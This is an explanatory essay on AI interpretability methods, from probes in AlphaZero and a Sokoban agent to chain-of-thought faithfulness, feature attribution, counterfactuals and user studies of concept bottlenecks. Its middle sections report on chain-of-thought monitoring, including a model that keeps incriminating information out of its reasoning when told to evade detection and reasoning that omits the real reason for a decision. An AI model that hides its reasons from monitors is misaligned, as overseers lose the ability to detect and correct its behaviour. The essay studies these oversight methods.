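Before it moves, AlphaZero searches through many possible continuations. The researchers took the continuation it selected and a worse one from the same search. They then looked for a *concept vector*, a set of weights, most of them zero, that gives the activations a higher weighted sum at each step of the selected continuation than at the same step of the worse one. For example, if AlphaZero selected a continuation because it made the pieces more active, the weighted sum might measure piece activity. For plans that avoid something, the weighted sum had to be lower in the selected continuation.

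This produced many vectors, and some applied to only one position. The researchers filtered them in two ways:

- **Can another program learn it?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final version in positions illustrating the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the concepts.
- **Is it new?** They checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the vector better than patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

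Out of every thousand vectors, about 17 would pass both filters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to learn the concepts. Each solved puzzles for three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then solved new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---:|---:|
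| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

The share of correct answers rose from 25% to 47%. Results improved for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and got worse for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but judging by the counts for the 13 concepts, it seems to be at least 0.3. The gain would still be statistically significant, but less strongly.

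It's less clear what the players learned. No comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the players may just have learned to look for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues raise this possibility but think it's less likely because players this strong already look for unusual ideas. They call the study a proof of concept.

The concepts also have no clear names. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened the black king, then retreated it to that square. The weakness makes a later queen sacrifice work. In another puzzle for the same concept, AlphaZero made a quiet queen move that prepared a pawn sacrifice. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactical threats for long-term aims, but admit that it isn't obvious exactly what the two positions have in common.

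The concepts became more readable in the sense that the players got better at predicting AlphaZero's moves, although they still missed over half of them. The players' scores can't show that AlphaZero uses the concept vectors, because people could learn from the examples even if the vectors were only associated with its choices. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) describes a more direct test, which is to amplify a vector inside the network and check whether the chosen moves change.

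### Changing a plan inside a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. A bad push can make a level unsolvable, so it helps to plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) investigated whether an agent that had learned the game by trial and error planned its moves, even though it had no explicit model of the rules.

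The board has 64 squares, and each of the network's three main layers keeps 32 activations for every square. The researchers trained probes to predict two things about each square:

- the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, if it ever does
- the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it, if it ever does

Each prediction is up, down, left, right or "never". The directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected routes from boxes to targets, though sometimes an arrow is missing.

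A probe for one square uses only that square's 32 activations and has 160 weights, so it can hardly compute a route across the board by itself. Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 games and tested them on 1,000 others, comparing the arrows with what the agent then did. Probes that used the raw board instead of the activations did far worse.

The researchers also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of a game. The board did not change, but the network kept computing, and the arrows became better predictions of the agent's later moves. This would be hard to explain if the agent were only reacting to the board.

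To test whether the agent uses these routes, the researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations of squares on the short route, and the weights for the right direction to a square at the start of the long one. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. There were 200 levels for the agent's own route and 200 for the route of a box, each set made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs. For comparison, they added random weights of about the same size. The figures are success rates in percent:

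| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe weights | Agent's route, random weights | Box's route, probe weights | Box's route, random weights |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The random weights were needed as a comparison because they also often sent the agent the long way round. Their effect varied enormously between sets, so those averages are rough. The gap is still wide for the agent's own route, and for the box it is widest in the last layer.

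This is much better evidence of causal use than the AlphaZero probes provide, because the researchers predicted a particular change in behaviour over a whole level and the agent usually behaved as predicted. The arrows are also easy to follow from one square to the next and have a clear meaning, which anyone can check by watching the rest of the game.

Bush and colleagues did not test whether the arrows are sufficient, which would have required holding them fixed while varying the rest of the network's activity. It is also unclear how widely the method applies. The researchers show examples of the agent planning in levels with extra boxes or with walls that appear and disappear, and they found signs of planning in another game, Mini PacMan. But they changed the plan only in levels they had designed for that purpose, and anyone reading a driving network this way would first have to guess which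 quantities it plans with.

### Reasons that a language model writes down

Language models often write a *chain of thought*, a series of reasoning steps, before they answer or act. Suppose a bank uses a language model to assess loans, and the model writes: "Monthly debt payments are 900 and income is 2,000. That is 45%, above the 40% limit. Refuse." The text appears to contain labelled intermediate quantities, which can be read without a probe. Some driving systems similarly write a reason before they plan a path.

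A language model produces text piece by piece, and each new piece depends on everything before it, including the model's own earlier words. The "45%" can therefore influence the word "Refuse". But the model's input still includes the whole application, so the applicant's address, for example, can influence the decision without appearing in the reasoning. Unlike a concept bottleneck, a chain of thought doesn't block this direct route from the application to the decision.

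Whether the model needs written reasoning depends mainly on how hard the task is. A network usually has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it writes the next piece of text. A long multiplication can take more steps than that, so the model has to write down partial results and use them later, and a wrong partial result will tend to produce a wrong answer. An easy decision may need no written steps. If an application is hopeless, the network could compute the refusal before it writes anything, and the written reasoning would only justify it.

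In many decisions, a model needs its written reasoning for some steps but not for others. The bank's model may need the text to calculate the 45% but not to decide how much weight to give it. An overseer who checked only the arithmetic would find it correct, but it may have had little to do with the refusal.

Designers can force a system to use what it writes. For example, the model could extract the 900 and the 2,000 from the application, and an ordinary program could divide them and apply the limit. *Lie to Me* (2026), a paper on how faithful written reasoning is, reviews an approach of this kind, which translates a problem into formal symbols. The approach avoids the question of faithfulness for structured problems, but many open-ended problems can't be translated this way.

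### Editing the reasoning and changing the input

When the written reasoning is optional, someone has to test whether the model used it. *Lie to Me* describes a study that edited the reasoning of Anthropic's Claude models in three ways. The loan example shows what each edit can reveal.

**Cutting the written reasoning short** tests whether the rest of it affects the model's decision. If the model still refuses the loan with only the first sentence in place, the 45% figure later in the reasoning may have made no difference.

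**Inserting a mistake** tests whether the answer depends on a step. The bank could change "900" to "500", which makes the ratio 25%, and let the model continue. If the answer is still a refusal, the ratio probably wasn't the reason. But the model might have silently corrected the error using the 900 in the application, so an unchanged answer needs further checking.

Paraphrasing the written reasoning tests whether its exact wording matters. If rewording the same facts changes the decision, the original wording carried information that a reader wouldn't get from its meaning. This resembles leakage through a concept score.

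These edits are causal checks like those on the Sokoban agent, but easier, because anyone can read the change. They show whether the text affects the decision but can't reveal a factor the text omits.

A tester has to change the input to find a factor that the written reasoning omits. Many researchers do this by adding a hint. They ask a model an exam question, then ask it again with a remark such as "I think the answer is C". If the answer switches to C, the remark probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it.

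A bank could change the address on applications to test whether a model's written reasoning gives the real reason for its decisions. Suppose it reruns 1,000 approved applications with a different address, and the model now refuses 50 of them, mentioning the neighbourhood in ten. If the address caused all 50 refusals, the reasoning gave the real reason in 20% of them. But a language model can give different answers to the same input by chance. If it would refuse 20 of the approved applications on a rerun with nothing changed, the address caused only about 30 of the refusals, and the share in which the reasoning gave the real reason could be as high as 33%.

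A third approach asks a model pairs of questions that can't both have the answer yes, such as "Is the Rhine longer than the Danube?" and "Is the Danube longer than the Rhine?" If the model says yes to both and supports each answer with a different argument, at least one of the arguments probably came after the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) lists such inconsistencies among the main signs of unfaithful reasoning. It finds that "thinking" models, which write a long chain of thought before they respond, are generally more faithful than other models, but not completely faithful.

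*Lie to Me* reviews research that reaches a similar conclusion. One study gave hints to three reasoning models, QwQ-32b, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and DeepSeek-R1, and found them substantially more faithful than comparable models that don't reason at length. It used only one kind of hint, a user's stated opinion, and one set of multiple-choice questions. Other work found that a model's faithfulness varies with the task and the structure of its reasoning. A model that passes these tests on exam questions may therefore fail them on loan applications, so the bank would have to run its own tests.

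Which text people read also matters. A reasoning model usually produces a long working text and then a short answer for the user. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the working text may be more faithful than the answer, and *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) studies how the two diverge in models with public weights. A refused borrower would normally get the short answer. If the bank copied the reasons from that answer into the refusal letter, the letter could easily leave out a factor that appears in the working text.

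### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

*Monitorability* is how well someone who reads the reasoning can detect the behaviour they are looking for. This is slightly different from whether every step is faithful, and it is often what an overseer wants to know. A text can look faithful and still be hard to monitor if it leaves out a key factor. For example, "The debt ratio is 45%, so refuse" may describe part of the process accurately, but an examiner could not tell from it that the address also mattered.

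OpenAI has published many of its monitorability tests for other companies to use, and has updated the documentation of several older models, from o3 to GPT-5.4, with their results. OpenAI's later *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, says that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes a stronger phrase from the model's technical documentation, "substantial decrease", and reports that the drop holds across most output lengths.

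OpenAI adds that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra breaks safety and security restrictions less often than Sol overall. OpenAI also found no sign of secret messages hidden in innocent-looking text. A model that can keep something out of its reasoning when told to may not do so in ordinary use. But these caveats don't restore much confidence in the written reasoning as an explanation. If a model can control what it writes about its reasons, an overseer needs other evidence that the reasons are complete.

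The overview doesn't give a cause for the decline. Fortune (2026) reported a design change that may be relevant to later models. Astra uses *looped transformers*, which run the same layers several times. This lets the model do more calculation before it writes anything, so fewer tasks require written reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune that they were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies taking the method further, until no readable reasoning is left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, urged OpenAI's chief scientist to lead work on an industry standard for monitorability.

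### Keeping the reasoning away from the graders

Training can also make written reasoning less faithful. In reinforcement learning, companies often use other language models to grade a model's output, and these grades affect its reward. If the graders read the chain of thought, the model may get a higher reward by writing reasons that they score highly. Suppose a grader marks down any loan assessment that mentions the applicant's neighbourhood. The model would get the same score whether it stopped using the neighbourhood or only stopped mentioning it.

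OpenAI therefore tries to hide the chain of thought from its graders during this training, so that they score only the answer or the action and the model isn't directly rewarded for making its reasoning look better. This removes an obvious pressure against faithful reasoning, but it doesn't guarantee faithfulness, since a model that learns to write more careful answers may start to write its reasoning the same way.

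The separation has not always worked. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses OpenAI's disclosure that graders saw the chain of thought in some of the training of its recent models. OpenAI examined the effects and became less concerned about these incidents, though it still expects that enough pressure of this kind would make reasoning harder to monitor. Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis. A second opinion is useful here because a company has an interest in finding that its own mistake did no harm.

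### Checking the words against the activations

OpenAI concludes from the Astra results that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. Probes are one candidate. An engineer could train one to predict the applicant's neighbourhood from the bank model's activations as it writes "Refuse". If changing those activations turned refusals into approvals while the text still discussed only debt, the text would omit part of the reason.

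A negative result would be weaker evidence, because the probe may have missed the way this network represents neighbourhoods, or the model may use a related factor that nobody thought to test, such as the name of the applicant's school. The engineer also needs the model's weights. A bank that rents a model from another company usually doesn't have them, so it can vary the application and compare the decisions but can't read the model's activations.

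## Explanations made after the fact for an opaque policy

A separate method produces after-the-fact explanations once a model is trained, and they mostly describe how the model's outputs depend on its inputs. Many need little more than the ability to query the model. For example, a bank that rents a model can't examine its activations, but it can submit as many applications as it likes and record the answers.

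### Dividing the credit among the inputs

*Feature attribution* gives each input, or feature, a share of the credit for an output. The best-known formula, the *Shapley value*, comes from game theory. A player's Shapley value is the average change in the result when that player joins the team, taken over every possible order of joining. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* illustrates this with a parliament in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. Any two parties can pass a law and none can do so alone, so each gets a third of the credit.

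The same method works on the two-second braking rule. Suppose the distance is either 30 or 60 metres, the closing speed is either 10 or 20 m/s, and the four combinations are equally common. The car brakes only at 30 metres and 20 m/s, when contact is 1.5 seconds away. The credit for braking comes out as follows:

1. Before either value is known, the chance of braking is 25%.
2. Learning the distance raises it to 50%, and then learning the speed raises it to 100%. The distance has added 25 points and the speed 50.
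3. In the other order, the speed adds 25 points and the distance 50.
4. On average, each adds 37.5 points. Together they account for the whole rise from 25% to 100%.

The shares are correct, but someone who knew only the shares would have no reason to divide the distance by the speed, so they couldn't work out that the car would also brake at 45 metres and 30 m/s.

The Shapley value is popular because it is the only formula that meets four conditions of fairness. For example, the shares must add up to the total, and an input that never changes the result must get nothing. Calculating the exact shares takes a lot of computation because it requires an output for every possible set of known inputs, so tools often estimate them. The pedestrian-braking policy of Chae and colleagues, for instance, has 15 inputs and therefore 32,768 such sets.

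### Where the shares mislead

When only some inputs are known, the method has to fill in the others, commonly in one of two ways. Suppose a network brakes exactly when the brake lights ahead are on. In the recorded traffic, the lights are on half the time, and the gap is closing exactly when they are on.

One way to fill in a missing input is to use values that accompany the known input in the recordings. Knowing that the gap is closing then raises the chance of braking from 50% to 100%, because the lights are always on at such moments. The gap and the lights get 25 points each, although the network ignores the gap. The other way is to draw the missing input without regard to the known one. The lights then get all 50 points, which is right. But this also tests the network on combinations that never occur in the recordings, such as a widening gap with the lights on, and the network may not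 have learned to respond sensibly to them.

Averaging can also hide the one input that matters. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two inputs, each 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is always 1. If the first is 0, the output is 1.5 when the second is 1 and −0.5 when it is 0. Suppose both inputs are 1:

| Known inputs | Average output |
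|---|---:|
| Neither | 0.75 |
| First only | 1 |
| Second only | 1.25 |
| Both | 1 |

Learning the first input before the second adds 0.25, and learning it after the second subtracts 0.25, so its average share is zero. The second input's share is 0.25. Yet changing only the second input would have left this output at 1, while changing only the first would have raised it to 1.5. Létoffé and colleagues want to base the shares on which inputs guarantee the output, and here the first input alone guarantees it.

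The problem extends beyond tiny models. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that SHAP, the standard tool for Shapley attribution, can do no better than random guessing when people use it to infer how a model behaves. The proof covers any moderately rich class of models, including neural networks. It doesn't show that SHAP always fails, but a user can't tell from the shares alone when it has. The paper suggests deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out.

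When inputs are correlated, equally accurate models can rely on different ones. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of such inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If a lender retrains its model, the main reason for refusals might therefore switch from income to debt with no change in accuracy.

### Highlighting parts of a picture

When the input is a picture, the explanation is often a *saliency map*, which highlights the areas that affected the output. Some methods blur one patch at a time and measure how much the output changes. Others use the network's internal parameters to calculate how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

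Gajcin and Dusparic describe how Greydanus and colleagues used blurring on Atari games. In one test, they added pixels to the screen that indicated an expert's likely move. A policy trained on these screens played well, but the maps showed that it relied on the hints. In Ms. Pac-Man, the maps showed that a policy that kept running into ghosts wasn't responding to them. Developers can use both findings without knowing anything else about the network.

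The maps show which areas matter, but not how the network uses them. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) shows a photograph of a husky with two maps, one of the evidence for "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute", that look almost the same. If a driving network's map highlights a pedestrian, the network may have detected that she is crossing, or it may brake for any dark shape near the kerb. The Pong maps similarly didn't show how heavily the networks depended on the opponent's paddle.

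### A tree that imitates a network

A *surrogate* is a simpler model that imitates an opaque one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, developed VIPER, which uses a trained network to produce a decision tree:

1. The network plays, and VIPER records each state and the action the network chose.
2. VIPER trains a tree to predict those actions.
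3. The tree plays. Its mistakes lead it into new situations, so VIPER records what the network would have done there and adds these examples to the others.
4. VIPER trains a new tree on the larger collection and repeats the cycle, 80 times in the case of Pong. It then keeps the best tree.

VIPER concentrates on states where a mistake would lose many points. If the worst action would lose 100 points in one state and 1 point in another, it samples the first state a hundred times as often. This keeps the trees smaller. VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (its questions and final actions) to play Pong perfectly, while an older method that treated all mistakes alike needed 7,967.

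An engineer could still use the network to make decisions and use the tree to describe it. The description is wrong wherever the tree and the network disagree, and even perfect agreement wouldn't show how the network decides. In Pong, the network received images, while the tree received the positions and movements of the ball and paddle. A branch that depends on the ball's height may capture a pattern in the network's play, but the network may never calculate that height. The mistake about race and COMPAS came from assuming that COMPAS used the same variables as its surrogate.

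The engineer could instead replace the network with the tree. The tree is then the policy, as with the SCoBots, and it is much easier to verify than a network. Bastani and colleagues tried this on a simplified Pong, where a 31-node tree played perfectly in tests. They then used a logic program to check all the allowed starting positions and found that when the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle could move back and forth and miss it. They added a branch that chose a safer action there and ran the check again. It took less than five seconds and proved that the repaired tree never loses.

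The original network didn't fail in that situation, but the researchers could not tell whether it failed in others. The proof covers only the tree, so if a company verified a tree and then sold the network, customers would have no guarantee about the product.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

A counterfactual explanation describes what would have led to a different result for an applicant. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of someone who was refused a loan with an income of £30,000 but would have got it with £45,000. They want such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better one next time. The CJEU was open to similar information in CK's case.

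To find one, a program starts with the applicant's data, x, and looks for altered data, x′, that make this sum as small as possible:

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here f is the model and y′ is the desired output. The first term penalises missing that output, and the second penalises moving far from the real data. The program increases λ until the output is close enough to y′. It repeats the search from several random starting points, which can produce different explanations.

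The answer depends heavily on d, the measure of distance. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades, then asked what would have given each student an average prediction. For one student with a low prediction, two measures of distance gave very different answers:

| | Earlier grade average | Entrance exam score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Actual values | 2.7 | 18.3 |
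| Counterfactual, raw units | 8.4 | 20.6 |
| Counterfactual, adjusted for each input's spread | 2.9 | 34.1 |

A grade average of 8.4 is impossible on the usual four-point scale. The researchers prefer a third measure, which divides the change in each input by that input's typical spread and adds up the results. It tends to produce explanations that change only a few inputs.

The search also changed Black students' race to white, which is evidence that the network's predictions depended on race. A counterfactual describes only some of the ways to change the result, so one that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that the predictions were independent of race.

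Counterfactuals work badly on raw images. A change too small for people to notice can make a network label an image as something else entirely, so the nearest counterfactual to a photograph of a clear road may look identical to it.

### What a refused borrower can do with it

Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object that people can't directly change a model's inputs. They have to do something, and what they do may change other inputs too.

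Suppose a lender adds an applicant's income in thousands to five times her years in her current job, and requires a total of at least 60. An applicant who earns 40,000 and has been in her job for two years scores 50. The lender tells her that she needs to earn 50,000. If she finds a new job at that salary, her years in the job fall to zero and she scores 50 again. If she stays for another year and gets a raise of only 5,000, she scores 45 + 15 = 60 and qualifies. The lender's explanation was true, but it didn't mention that changing jobs, the most obvious way to reach that salary, would lose her the points for her years in the job.

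The measure of distance also affects the advice. Suppose another applicant could qualify by earning $6,000 more or by staying in a job for another year. If the measure, based on the lender's data, counts $5,000 as equal to a year, the extra year is the smaller change. If it counts $10,000 as equal to a year, the raise is smaller. Neither figure reflects how hard each change would be for this applicant.

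Barocas and colleagues add that lenders retrain their models, so an applicant may follow the advice and still be refused. Wachter and colleagues think the law should make lenders honour the original explanation. Lenders also decide which counterfactual to disclose, and could choose one that leads to an expensive loan instead of a cheap one. Disclosing many counterfactuals would help, but enough of them would reveal the model, which many lenders want to keep secret.

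Necessary and sufficient counterfactual reasons are also generally hard to compute. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary reasons, which are short but may not exist, from sufficient reasons, which always exist but can be very numerous.

### One decision among many

Explaining a policy is harder because each action affects the situations that follow. In the taxi example, a taxi with 9 units of fuel goes to refuel, but with 10 units it would have collected the passenger first. This counterfactual explanation is true, but every move uses a unit of fuel, so the taxi could have had 10 units at this point only if it had started with more fuel or taken a shorter route. If no shorter route exists, the explanation describes a situation the taxi could not have reached by driving differently. The explanation also leaves out the reason for refuelling, as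 would a saliency map, which covers only the current state.

Attribution also requires choosing what to explain. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* separates the action a policy takes, the outcome that follows and the prediction of that outcome, and says that earlier studies often mixed them up. An input can contribute a different amount to each.

There may also be too many decisions to explain. A car that chooses a braking force ten times a second makes 50 choices in the five seconds before a crash. The HIGHLIGHTS method, which Gajcin and Dusparic describe, selects the moments when the policy's own value estimates for the best and worst actions differ most. This could help an investigator decide where to look, but if the policy wrongly estimated that all its actions were safe at the most important moment, HIGHLIGHTS would miss that moment.

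### Rudin's argument

Rudin thinks people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. She argues that an explanation that matched a model perfectly would be equivalent to it, so nobody would need the original. Any other explanation must be wrong in some cases, and anyone looking for a fault has to check both the model and the explanation.

This argument is strong against using surrogates as descriptions but weaker against counterfactuals, because "you would have got the loan with £45,000" can be exactly true without describing the whole model. Rudin mainly objects to counterfactuals because what counts as the smallest change differs between people, often for reasons that aren't in the database.

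Her main example is COMPAS, which can require more than 130 pieces of information about a defendant. If clerks make independent mistakes in 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake. She compares COMPAS with a short list of rules that a program learned from records in Broward County, Florida. The list predicts an arrest within two years for three groups: men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three. On the county's data, COMPAS and the list produce similar numbers of false positives and false negatives.

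Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate interpretable model exists. Rudin's milder alternative is to require companies that introduce opaque models to report how accurate interpretable ones are.

### Replies to Rudin

Some inputs, such as pixels, mean nothing individually. Rudin and colleagues accept that neural networks have an advantage on such data, but wrote in 2021 that interpretable networks could match opaque ones even on difficult images. Their examples included the concept bottlenecks of Koh and colleagues. The claim is less convincing after the 2026 audit by Saralajew and colleagues, which suggests that much of the bird models' accuracy came from information that the named concepts don't describe. The staged eye-scan system is a better example for Rudin because its map of the retina didn't reduce accuracy, although its last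 step is still opaque.

Readable forms can also grow too large to read. VIPER balanced a pole with a three-node tree, but it needed 9,757 nodes to control a simulated running robot, and that tree still scored slightly below the network. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that people can't work through the calculations of such deep trees. Some of this size is avoidable, since *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER's trees don't achieve the best balance between size and performance. But in 2026 experiments by Raman and colleagues, a Pong policy encountered 1,951 combinations of concepts, which suggests that better methods won't make every policy short. Trees too large for people to read can still be useful because a computer can verify them.

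How much accuracy is lost depends on the task. The two-layer credit model was as accurate as competing opaque models. In the 2026 *Prism* experiments, the grouping method worked in Go but failed in Breakout. Even in Go, it fell short of what Rudin wants because the groups had no names.

I think Rudin is right about most credit and criminal-justice scores, but the recent evidence doesn't support extending her argument to every system that works from images or controls a machine. Her milder proposal suits this uncertainty because companies would have to measure how much accuracy they would lose by using an interpretable model in each case. Even if a company shows that it needs an opaque model, its after-the-fact explanations are no more faithful. The 2026 results on attribution give more reason to doubt such explanations than there was when Rudin wrote.

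### What these methods are good for

These methods can be useful without revealing an intermediate quantity. A borrower can use a counterfactual to plan a new application, provided the lender checks that the change is possible and keeps its word. A developer can use a saliency map to find out that a network relies on something irrelevant. Rudin mentions a medical network that relied on the word "portable" printed on X-rays, and concedes that even an after-the-fact explanation would have exposed this. An overseer can change an applicant's race and rerun the model, which tests for discrimination more directly than a list of shares.

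Explanations made after the fact are much less suitable for showing the procedure the system actually applied. For example, a doctor deciding whether to override a dose needs to know whether the system misjudged the patient's condition, and a list of influential inputs won't necessarily show that.

Enough counterfactuals can suggest an intermediate quantity. Suppose an engineer finds that a car starts to brake just under 20 metres from an obstacle when closing at 10 m/s, just under 40 metres at 20 m/s and just under 60 metres at 30 m/s. She would probably guess that it brakes when contact is less than two seconds away. She could then test the guess at other speeds and with the brake lights ahead switched off. If the guess held, she could predict the car's braking in similar conditions, but she would have to look inside the network to learn whether it calculates a time to contact.

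## Whether people judge decisions better with intermediate quantities

Intermediate quantities could meet every technical condition and still not help someone with little time to use them. An engineer who can query a car's network as often as she likes has time to work out what it responds to, but a loan officer with forty applications to clear doesn't. Researchers have therefore run experiments to see what people do with these quantities.

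### What to measure

The obvious measure is how accurate the person and the system are together, compared with each of them alone. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, reviewed earlier studies in which explanations had seemed to help and found that the system alone would nearly always have done better. In one study, people predicting someone's income bracket were right 65% of the time without help and 73% with it, but the system alone was right 75% of the time.

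Overall accuracy can also hide how many of a system's mistakes people catch. Suppose a system recommends the right decision on 80 of 100 loan applications. One officer follows 70 of the 80 correct recommendations and overrules 12 of the 20 wrong ones, so she makes 82 correct decisions. A colleague who also sees explanations follows 76 of the correct ones but overrules 6 of the wrong ones. He makes 82 correct decisions too, but catches half as many of the system's errors. Researchers therefore need to report separately what people do when the system is wrong.

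A third measure is whether people can predict what the system will do next. This tests whether they understand the system, but not whether they know when it is wrong. Someone may know exactly when a car will brake under the two-second rule without realising that two seconds is too short on ice.

Trust is the fourth, and more of it isn't always better. People should rely on the system more when it is right than when it is wrong, and observing their behaviour is a better test of this than giving them a questionnaire.

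### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

Asking people whether an explanation helped takes much less work than measuring whether it did. Bansal and colleagues did both in three tasks. When the system gave its recommendation and a confidence score, 57%, 49% and 45% of participants said its help was useful. When it also gave explanations written by a person, the figures rose to 70%, 65% and 63%, but accuracy did not rise significantly in any task.

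Stated confidence can mislead in the same way. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018), people priced apartments with the help of a formula. In the first experiment, people who could see a short formula reported slightly more confidence in its predictions than people who got the same predictions from a longer, hidden formula, but they followed the predictions no more closely.

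### Emails, sparrows and six concepts

*Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, September 2026) reports one of the few large tests of concept bottlenecks with human users. Of the 705 participants, 363 judged whether emails were legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 judged which of two sparrow species a photograph showed. Each person judged ten items and received no feedback on their answers.

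The researchers assigned participants to four levels of support:

- no help
- the model's label, such as "fraudulent"
- the label and six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest", in boxes that were blue if the model had detected the concept and grey if it hadn't
- the same boxes, which participants could click to change a concept and see whether the label changed

For every participant, the model labelled eight items correctly and two incorrectly. These are the percentages that people got right:

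| Support | Emails | Birds |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Label only | 81 | 79 |
| Label and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Label and concepts they could change | 83 | 83 |

On the emails, all three kinds of help improved accuracy, with no statistically significant differences among them. Most of the gain came from the label.

The concepts made a difference on the emails that the model got wrong. People who saw fixed concepts judged 68% of these correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. People with no help did about as well as those who saw the concepts. The concepts seem to have protected people from being misled by the label, but they didn't make anyone better at spotting fraud than they would have been without the model.

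With birds, by contrast, both groups given concepts did significantly better than unaided people, while the group given only the label did not. However, neither concept group did significantly better than the label-only group. The benefit came from birds that the model had labelled correctly. On those, people given fixed concepts were right 90% of the time, compared with 74% for unaided people.

The overall figures imply that unaided people got roughly 70% of the mislabelled birds right, and that people shown the label got between 50% and 55% right, with or without fixed concepts. The groups were too small for these differences to be statistically significant, but they don't suggest that just seeing the concepts helped people notice a wrong species.

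### What people did when they could change a concept

Participants mostly used the clickable boxes as the designers of concept bottlenecks intend. On the emails, they changed 22% of the concepts the model got wrong and 9% of those it got right. On the birds, they changed 33% and 5%, respectively.

Changing concepts didn't make people more accurate on the emails. On the birds, people were right 88% of the time when they changed at least one concept and 79% when they changed none. About a third of the participants who could change concepts never did so in either task. When Bogani and colleagues excluded them from the bird results, the group's accuracy rose from 83% to 86%, and its lead over the label-only group's 79% was just large enough to be statistically significant.

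That last comparison is the main evidence that interaction works better than a label alone, but people who bothered to click may be more careful in general. The researchers could not remove the equally careless people from the label-only group, because that group had nothing to click. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that carefulness is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because leaving out the non-clickers didn't produce a comparable improvement on the emails.

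Their supplementary tables make this reply less convincing. On the emails, the odds of a correct answer for people with help were 1.65 times those of unaided people before the exclusion and 2.04 times after it. On the birds, the ratio rose from 1.98 to 2.69. The rise on the emails was smaller, but still more than half as large as the rise on the birds.

### How well the concepts matched their names

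The experiment also shows how hard it is to give people concepts that meet the technical conditions. Bogani and colleagues reworded some of the dataset's labels to make them easier to understand, but this changed what the labels described. The detector for "crested head", meaning a tuft of feathers, had learned from the label "brown crown", which describes a colour. The detector for "warm-coloured eyebrow" had learned from a label for the nape. Someone who checked the photograph for a crest was therefore checking for something the detector had never learned to find.

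Some detectors were also poor. By the dataset's labels, the email model detected only 7% of the test emails with a request to open an attachment, and 24% of those with a request for a reply.

The boxes did not fully determine the label either, because the model also used how strongly it had detected each concept, which the screen did not show. The instructions included a warning that the same pattern of boxes could lead to different labels. Better concepts might therefore have helped people more.

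Wrong concepts can also make people reject good advice. In an exploratory analysis of the bird task, people who saw fixed concepts tended to follow correct labels less often as the number of wrongly detected concepts rose. People who could change the concepts showed no such tendency. The difference between the groups was barely statistically significant.

Being able to change concepts may also lower people's opinion of a model. Overall trust didn't differ significantly among the groups, but in both tasks, people who had used the boxes agreed less than the label-only group that the system could outperform a novice. This might be reasonable, since the model got two items in ten wrong.

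### When concepts are likely to help

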